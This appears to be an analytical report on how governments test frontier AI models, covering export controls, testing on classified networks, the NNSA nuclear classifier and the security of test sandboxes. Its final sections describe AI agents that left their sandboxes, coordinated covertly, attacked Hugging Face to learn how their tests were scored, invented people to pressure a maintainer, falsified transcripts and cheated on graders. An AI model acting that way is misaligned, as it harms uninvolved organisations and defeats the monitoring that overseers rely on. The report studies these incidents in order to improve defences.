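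The Pentagon's supply-chain designation was not the cause. It limits what the military may use, whereas the export order, which a different department issued under different laws, limited what foreigners could use. The NSA had reportedly been using Mythos since April despite the designation. Sacks, who was defending the administration, denied that the export order was connected to the earlier disputes. The bad relations may have made officials less patient, but an evaluator who wanted the model back in June had to follow the Commerce Department's decisions, because a Pentagon exemption would not have restored access.

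### Allied testers

UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The order then applied to the institute as a foreign government body, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it continue. It is not publicly known whether a British test was under way on 12 June. The institute had access to Mythos 5 later in the summer, since it published findings about the model's unsanctioned behaviour.

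The end of the export controls did not restore allies' earlier access. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government about international partners. This may help to explain ENISA's long wait for the model. The export controls account for less than three weeks of that wait.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before releasing it on 1 September, and the reason became clearer later that month. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) relays a Politico report of 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that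 this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Yet the British government told ITPro, when the news about Mythos 5.1 broke, that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements can be true if American testers had already finished with Astra. In that case the policy made the British wait until the Americans had finished, and they missed a pre-release test only when the developer released the model before then.

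The September measure was a request, with no licence and no reported penalty, so a developer could in principle have refused. But Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could turn a disagreement into an export order, and OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Given this history, neither company had much reason to risk refusing the September request.

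The administration then allowed developers to share unreleased models with UK AISI again, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

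UK AISI now tests American models on roughly the old terms. The developer must agree, and the White House must not object. The institute received Mythos 5.2 before release. This counts against the forecast by Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute that the September refusal was "just the start of what is to come", quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the evidence for the reversal is a press report, and the reversal was a political decision that another could undo. Much less is public about how the order affected the institutes in Japan, France and other allied countries.

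Researchers at the University of Surrey advise allied countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. This fits the events of 2026, because no promise from Anthropic could have overridden an export order. But the guarantee would have to bind the American government, which has so far avoided committing itself. A British evaluator planning a test could make the more modest request of a standing licence in advance, worded like Lutnick's letter of 26 June, that names the institute and covers its foreign employees.

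### Citizenship at CAISI

CAISI avoids the deemed-export problem among its own staff by requiring US citizenship, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. This is stricter than the export rules, which let green-card holders handle controlled technology as citizens can. Citizenship also makes it easier to get the clearances that joint work with the intelligence agencies may require.

CAISI cannot hire non-citizens at any salary, which shrinks its pool of recruits in a field that draws people from many countries. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that security and technology companies depend on non-citizens in engineering and research, and that broad restrictions can "fracture teams". In autumn 2026, however, none of the teams on CAISI's careers page was hiring, so the citizenship rule was not the reason its posts were unfilled.

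The requirement covers employees, so the same problem can still arise with outside collaborators. If CAISI shares a model's weights or sensitive transcripts with a university laboratory, the export rules may apply to each foreign student who can open the files. The simplest precaution is to give partners the test tasks and scores but restrict the model and its raw answers to CAISI staff.

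## Testing on classified networks

A model that correctly explained a detail of warhead design would put a state secret on whatever machine stored its answer. Restricting raw answers to a few trusted staff would not be enough. Evaluators who run this risk need a classified network, and few frontier models are available on one.

### When a test has to be secret

A test belongs on a classified network if its questions, the model's likely answers or the threat information behind it are classified.

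The need for classified testing is clearest for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a government document. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A language model trained on public text could in principle do the same, so an evaluator cannot assume its answers will be harmless just because its training data contained no secrets.

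Grading the answers can also give secrets away. If a weapons scientist told a developer which of a model's ten answers was correct, the scientist would confirm the fact in that answer. Giving only an overall score is safer, but even that can reveal something if the developer knows the questions.

A test question can itself be secret. For example, a prompt asking a model to exploit a particular flaw in a military radio would reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. According to New York Times reporting relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. It has also evaluated how well the model identifies weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, whose governments would all find the results valuable.

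Sometimes the developer produces the sensitive information. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. A classified network would protect the government's tests of such a model but not the copy on the developer's own servers.

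Most evaluations don't need a classified network because they contain no secrets. Examples include tests on an imitation company network with invented files and tests of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a document.

### Getting a model onto the network

A classified network is cut off from the developer's usual interface, so somebody has to install a copy of the model inside it. The agency doesn't necessarily get access to the weights, because a cloud company can hold them in its classified data centre and offer the agency an interface. The evaluator then has a private connection but may be no more able than an ordinary customer to retrain the model or examine its internals.

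The hosting environment needs approval for the category of secret information as well as its classification level. In June 2026 the NNSA announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA 2026). It was the first cloud approved to process such data across the whole agency. The NNSA plans to use it for engineering, simulation and AI for scientific discovery, and its announcement doesn't mention testing frontier models. Still, an evaluation team could save a lot of time if it could add a model to a shared environment that the laboratories already use. Questions involving Top Secret information would still need a different system.

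Few companies can provide this hosting. Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until the 2026 dispute. Fortune (2026) credits a 2024 deal in which Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, ran the platform and AWS ran the underlying cloud. More suppliers are now entering the market. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. CoreWeave would supply the cloud, and Leidos, a defence contractor, would handle the accreditation. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits.

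Evaluators also need clearances, and so do any of the developer's engineers who install the model or work out why it is failing. OpenAI promised to keep "cleared OpenAI personnel" involved in its classified work for the Pentagon, according to a statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use their AI for war*. A developer without cleared engineers has to rely on its cloud partner, whose staff may know little about how the model behaves. Similarly, an evaluation team can't use its best AI researchers on this work if they lack clearances. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, sets up a strategic reserve of outside AI experts, which may eventually help.

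A signed contract is of little use until all of these things are in place. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. In May, the CIA and the NSA reportedly still could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

Once the model is running, evaluators should check that it matches the one they meant to test. The classified copy may be an older version or have different filters, and the software around it may give it fewer tools. To check, they can simply run the same unclassified questions on the copy and through the developer's ordinary interface. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, results from the classified tests may not apply to the model the public uses.

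### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-documented classified test of a frontier model is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic prepared Claude for that environment through its existing partnership with AWS, several months before it joined Palantir and AWS in offering Claude to intelligence agencies. The test therefore didn't have to wait for the agencies to be ready to adopt Claude.

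In the pilot, NNSA specialists tried to get Claude to reveal weapons information. The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the public had been using since June 2024. Neither side published the findings, so the public does not know whether Claude revealed anything dangerous.

After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a tool for use outside the classified network. The NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to receive it. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

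The list of warning signs got around the secrecy problem because Anthropic needed to know what a dangerous conversation looks like, not the correct answers to the dangerous questions. But the most revealing warning signs may have been too secret to include. If an obscure question would show that someone had found the right approach to a weapon, listing it would have revealed that approach to Anthropic's staff.

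The NNSA could not share its classified material with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

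The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Anthropic announced these results in August 2025, when it was already using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic.

#### What 300 prompts can show

The published percentages are enough to estimate the size of each group. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share must have been about 73%. A set of 316 prompts would fit all the figures.

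| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

With 231 harmful prompts, the detection rate has a fair amount of sampling error (the 95% confidence interval is about 91% to 97%), but it is still a good result for a first version.

The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence because it rests on only about 85 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in the test (0.965^85), so the test cannot rule out a rate nearly that high.

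Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, since almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose that a million conversations touch on nuclear topics and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it wrongly flagged one benign conversation in a thousand, it would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be real. At that rate, a test with 85 benign prompts has a 92% chance of showing no false alarms.

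When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged real conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A cheap filter that makes some mistakes can therefore still be useful if its flags are reviewed more carefully.

The test prompts were not a fair sample of real conversations, though all these calculations treat them as one. The classifier and the test both drew on the NNSA's guidance, so the test prompts probably resembled what Anthropic built the classifier to recognise. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it measured the final scores on fresh prompts or ones it had already used to improve the classifier. A real spy would disguise the request, perhaps by splitting it into innocent-looking questions across several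 accounts. The classifier caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running, but they were using deliberately concerning prompts.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% as benign conversations that the tool had wrongly flagged, then corrected the story, as they were harmful conversations that it had missed. A miss is more serious because it may let someone continue working on a weapon, while a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time. Someone who tries repeatedly is somewhat more likely to be caught. If each conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping detection, two in a row would escape only about 0.3% of the time. But misses are unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that worked once will probably work again.

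A harder objection is that the classifier may guard against a danger that doesn't exist. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* summarises the view of its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a high detection rate doesn't measure how much Claude knows. But Phillips's bomb design shows that someone can assemble a secret from public information, so Claude could pose a danger even if its training data contained no secrets. The NNSA's red teaming could have settled whether the models it tested posed that danger, but its results remain secret.

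The method is more useful than the scores for planning similar projects. The specialists tested the model in secret and gave the developer only what it needed to build a defence. The same approach might work for chemical weapons or attacks on military networks, provided the agency can describe the warning signs without revealing secret information. The March 2026 pause on Anthropic's work with the NNSA probably interrupted the nuclear testing.

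### Not enough of the right chips

Even after a model is approved, agencies need hardware that can run it. In May 2026, current and former officials said a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which need these chips. Their account appears in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The White House called the account "selectively sourced" and "unverified".

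Newer chips matter partly because a model's weights have to fit into the memory of chips that can exchange data quickly. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 2,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. A typical older server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the model would have to be split across at least four servers with slower links between them. One Grace Blackwell rack connects 72 chips with roughly 13,000 gigabytes in total. Developers also write their software for particular chips, and adapting it to older ones takes work that a company may not want to do for one customer.

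The White House approved a secret $9 billion request, partly to pay for facilities that can use Grace Blackwell chips, but Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity sooner. Neither sum could solve the problem quickly, because the chips need large amounts of electricity and liquid cooling, and classified data centres must be physically separate and meet stricter security rules. A cloud company therefore cannot simply convert a commercial building.

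Constantin's account of the CoreWeave project seems to contradict this by describing the constraint as "not chips but clearance", but both accounts fit a shortage of new chips in accredited buildings. CoreWeave already rents out large numbers of advanced chips but lacked permission to run them in secret facilities, while the agencies had such facilities without enough suitable chips. The security rules explain some of the delay, as do earlier budgets, in which the agencies had not set aside enough money for accredited facilities.

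#### Which models get tested

Mythos runs best on the new chips but can run on the previous generation. The officials said this was why Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using it despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* describes the model as supposedly the only short-term fix for the agency's classified networks. The NSA and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data and omit the "any lawful use" language that had caused the dispute.

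If this account is accurate, the NSA's choice of model depended heavily on its old hardware. Mythos was well worth testing because it could find security flaws. But OpenAI's newest models also needed testing, and they were left off the secret network for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were.

Uneven testing could distort comparisons between companies. An agency that finds serious dangers in Mythos and has no results for ChatGPT might conclude that Anthropic's model is riskier only because it tested that model more thoroughly. The same problem could affect the list of covered frontier models under the June executive order if the secret benchmark needs hardware that can't run every candidate.

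Old chips can also affect the results for models they can run. A slower machine completes fewer attempts in the same time, so the results can understate a model's abilities, as they can when computing is capped. If the agency uses a smaller or compressed version instead, it may be testing a weaker model than the one a criminal could use. The agency should therefore report the hardware, the model version and the number of attempts, even if the questions have to stay secret.

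Besides more chips, the NSA needed a separate agreement, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover it. The agency could have done some work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

Open-weight models are legally the easiest to copy onto a secret network, though the largest still need a lot of memory. In August, the White House told developers that the government's new voluntary testing programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One. The NSA can still download and test them outside the programme. Leaving them out makes some sense for a programme about early access, but its list of tested models may therefore omit important ones.

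The situation in late 2026 is less clear. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an August conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say which ones it had or whether any were unreleased. As Defense One points out, "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy in a government environment or testing the security of classified networks. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA was checking unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He did not say where it ran them, so his report does not show that the chip shortage was over.

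### TRAINS and the link to unclassified testing

Agencies with classified knowledge often don't have the models. CAISI has agreements with the developers but does its own testing at the unclassified level. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which is meant to bring the agencies' knowledge and the models together.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up a government taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, infrastructure and conventional weapons. Members are supposed to lend each other experts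 and equipment, develop test methods and red-team jointly.

CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing and allow evaluators from other agencies to take part. A NIST briefing from March 2026 calls CAISI the "central hub" for model testing within the government and lists sharing findings with national security agencies as one of the aims of TRAINS.

A sensible division of labour would have CAISI test a new model broadly with unclassified questions and look for signs of trouble, such as unusually good answers about making a toxin. Specialists would then examine those areas on a classified network, using what they know about real weapons programmes. This would reserve scarce chips and cleared staff for the questions that need them. Public documents describe the arrangements that make this possible, but not a complete joint test, so it is hard to tell how often such tests happen.

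Screening with CAISI's unclassified questions could miss a dangerous model, since one might score poorly on them and still be able to provide dangerous information they don't cover. The agencies could check this by running both the unclassified and classified questions on a few models. If the scores rise and fall together, CAISI's results are a reasonable guide to the classified results. Otherwise, the agencies would have to run the classified questions on more models or improve CAISI's questions.

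Information moves more easily into classified testing than out of it. CAISI can send all its results to a cleared scientist at a nuclear laboratory, but the scientist may be able to reply only that the model needs stronger safeguards. The developer then has to fix a problem without seeing an example of it. The NNSA's list of indicators was useful because it gave Anthropic more detail than a verdict would have.

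TRAINS also has an uncertain basis. NIST described it as a way of carrying out the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, which NSPM-11 has since replaced, according to Carahsoft (2026), a government technology supplier. This doesn't abolish the taskforce. But NSPM-11 addresses several of its member departments and not the Commerce Department, so the taskforce's chair may have less influence over secret testing than the agencies it is supposed to coordinate.

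The NSA may also be taking over part of CAISI's role. CAISI has tested leading unreleased models, so VandeHei overstates the case in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. His claim is more plausible for codebreaking and attacks on military networks, where the NSA has decades of secret experience. The developers told both bodies about their progress on encryption, which suggests that CAISI still matters as a point of contact even where it is not the main expert.

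### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Testing on classified networks lets evaluators use knowledge that no private tester can lawfully have. A university chemist can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know which step has caused actual weapons programmes to fail. An average score greatly overstates the danger of a model that explains the easy steps well but fails at that one, and could understate the danger of a model that scores poorly overall but solves it.

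Secrecy also keeps test questions useful. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat the answers from memory. Developers can also tune a model to a test they have seen. When an agency tests a copy of the model that the government controls, the developers see neither the questions nor the replies, so the agency can use the same questions for years to compare successive models.

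The main drawback of testing on classified networks is delay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for eight months when the NNSA's pilot ended, and the classifier came 16 months after the tests began. That pace may be acceptable for research into a new method, but it would be far too slow for deciding whether to release a model, particularly under an executive order that allows 30 days.

Secret tests are also harder to correct. Outside researchers often find mistakes in public tests, such as wrong answers in the answer key or tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Few people can check a classified test for such mistakes, and those who can may work for the agency that wrote it. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models but doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests behind those decisions were sound. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency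 and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises a similar concern about the classified cyber benchmark. Cleared experts from outside the agency could check the questions and rescore a sample of the answers without making either public.

An evaluator should therefore move as little of a test as possible onto the classified network. Most testing of cyber capability can use invented targets on ordinary machines, with a short secret test against real military systems. Less of the testing for nuclear weapons knowledge can be done outside the classified network, because any good answer may be secret. An agency that expects to test for this knowledge needs the hosting, chips and cleared staff in place before the next model arrives.

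## Keeping the test environment secure and realistic

A cyber test can do real harm even if its targets are invented and it contains no secrets. Several times in 2026, AI agents meant to attack imitation networks broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Evaluators also hold things worth stealing, such as unreleased models and test questions that could serve as a list of ways to cause harm. Strict network rules slow testing down, but they protect against both stray attacks and theft.

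### How agents reached real systems

The largest case happened at OpenAI in July. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software through a shared package service and began leaving each other notes there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers.

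The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so the counts are approximate.

The agents got onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service, so no checklist would have listed them. But the notes had begun in May and did not require exploiting any flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents shared one set of credentials for the service. NIST's catalogue of security controls for agencies has long included giving each user only the access it needs and preventing information from passing between users of a shared resource.

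OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI rebuilt the package service after it crashed in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

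*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's first three cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, so it didn't have to break out of the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that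 one of its models also attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment.

The usual rule for such a machine is to block all outgoing traffic except what someone has approved. NIST's catalogue includes this rule at the moderate level and above. Someone then has to test the block from inside. Trying to open a public web page would have exposed the mistake, but the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

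UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, on machines separated from its own systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

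Those ten runs were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, so the real difference between the models may be smaller.

A list of approved websites would have blocked most of this, and UK AISI already used such controls in its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It needed to reassess the risk before it ran Mythos 5. A new model can trigger such a reassessment under the American authorization procedure, though this looks like needless paperwork to a team that tests a new model every few weeks.

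The AI Security Institute had also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described on 21 July. Staff had accidentally made the test unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. According to The Decoder, the institute said the attempt might have worked against weaker infrastructure.

#### What the cases have in common

Unsolvable tasks contributed to several of the incidents. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. UK AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The easiest precaution may therefore be to have someone solve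 each task before an agent tries it.

The incidents also suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's good behaviour to contain it. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that they weren't in a simulation and had acted recklessly. In a simulated rerun, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an evaluator to leave a connection open.

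Ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm at both UK AISI and OpenAI. UK AISI's tools flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI also has a more specialised monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It wasn't running on these tests, but OpenAI says the current version would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. However, when Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its own cases, they missed Mythos 5 because its reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did better. A simple rule that flags any unapproved connection is cruder, but a model's reasoning can't affect it.

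#### The price of a loose setup

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, after work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. The pause lasted about nine weeks, roughly the length of two 30-day testing windows under Executive Order 14409. A stricter setup in July would probably have delayed the institute less.

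Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and staff verify this before each evaluation.
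- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, so that staff can fix any weakness it finds.
- Evaluators confirm that every task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and makes no claims about the environment that might turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

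These rules are sensible, and most would be familiar to a government security office. But a government evaluator has to follow IT rules written by the company whose model it is testing. An evaluator who wants internet access now has to discuss it with Anthropic, which can withhold the model if it isn't satisfied.

### What a sealed environment leaves out

Real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and read a program's source code. An agent that can't do any of this during a test may fail at a task it could manage outside it, and the evaluator will then report that the model is safer than it is.

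CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives some idea of what agents lose without internet access. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software. In cyber tests, they also consulted manuals and, for codebreaking puzzles, a public database of factored numbers, as a human expert would. CAISI therefore decided to run coding tests fully offline but to let agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites.

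CAISI published this policy in late 2025, before OpenAI's agents used a package service to get out of their sandbox. The policy is still reasonable, but the package service now needs as much protection as any other exit. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the packages would let agents install software without being able to leave notes for each other.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much isolation lowers a frontier model's score. The nearest figure in CAISI's *Background* comes from the company Scale AI, which found that models scored about 15% lower when it blocked Hugging Face. But Hugging Face hosted the answers to many of the tests, and much of the drop probably occurred because models could no longer cheat. When scores fall after an evaluator closes the network, the evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out whether the agents lost their tools or their access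 to the answers.

### Why open access also spoils results

CAISI searched the records of its past tests for cheating, which it defines as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, even if the agent breaks no stated rule. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports how often cheating produced a successful result. The rates are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases.

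| Test | How agents cheated | Share of runs, at least | Would a sealed network prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up or installed newer code | 0.1% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the grading tests | 0.2% | No |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the flaw | 4.8% | No |

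Cheating through the internet was rare, and the most common kind of cheating did not require internet access. Suppose a model appears to solve 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, but 4.8% of its runs succeed by crashing the server. Its true success rate is about 15%. Sealing the network would not correct this error, so the evaluator has to fix the scoring.

The low rates for online cheating may not last, either. CAISI cites work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made standard tests impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

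Differences in network access also make scores hard to compare. Only by reading other evaluators' published transcripts did CAISI learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. A government that compares its own results with a developer's could easily make the same mistake.

Precise rules for agents can keep some realism in a test. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt forbade agents to look up further details of a flaw, which seemed to rule out downloading the program's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. The new prompt allows the download but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. CAISI recommends having AI reviewers read the transcripts and marking a run as failed if the agent broke the rules.

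This works only if the transcripts are reliable. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if an agent disguised what a command did without changing the log itself. Either way, the evaluator should also record network traffic on a machine the agent can't reach.

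### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators also want a realistic test because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Monitors may miss the difference, since several properties that let them catch a misbehaving model are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

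A missing internet connection might make a model suspect a test, but so might a contrived task or a company with no history. An evaluator could check whether the connection matters by giving the model the same task with and without access to a list of approved sites, and comparing how often it mentions a test. The comparison would be rough, because a model may mention a test without having concluded that it is in one, or suspect a test without mentioning it.

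A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort results in either direction. The more common concern is that the model might behave well only because it expects someone to be watching. In Anthropic's reruns, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Such a test could overstate how dangerous a model would be in ordinary use. It could also show what the model would do whenever it mistook a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

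### Choosing a setup

| Setup | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, with software installed in advance | Outsiders and the test questions | Agents lack any tool that staff didn't think to include |
| Approved sites and packages only | Outsiders, and the agents' ordinary tools | Every approved service is a possible way out |
| Private copy of part of the web | Outsiders, and much of the realism | Staff must build it and keep it up to date, and a model may notice the gaps |
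| Open internet with live monitoring and an automatic stop | Realism | Strangers' safety depends on the monitor |

Coding tests rarely need more than the sealed setup. For most cyber tests, a short list of approved sites is a good default, particularly if staff also run a sample of the tasks fully sealed. If the scores match, the evaluator can run the remaining tasks sealed too. Open internet access is hard to justify for a model with its safeguards off, because the people it could harm haven't agreed to take part. Evaluators who want it should be able to name a question they couldn't answer with a private copy of the web.

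A setup is too loose if one run can find files or accounts left by another, or if the network log contains an address that nobody approved, even a harmless one. It is also too loose if nobody knows who last tested the network block from inside the environment, or who has the authority to stop a run overnight. A sudden jump in scores is another warning sign, especially when the successful transcripts differ greatly from the intended solution.

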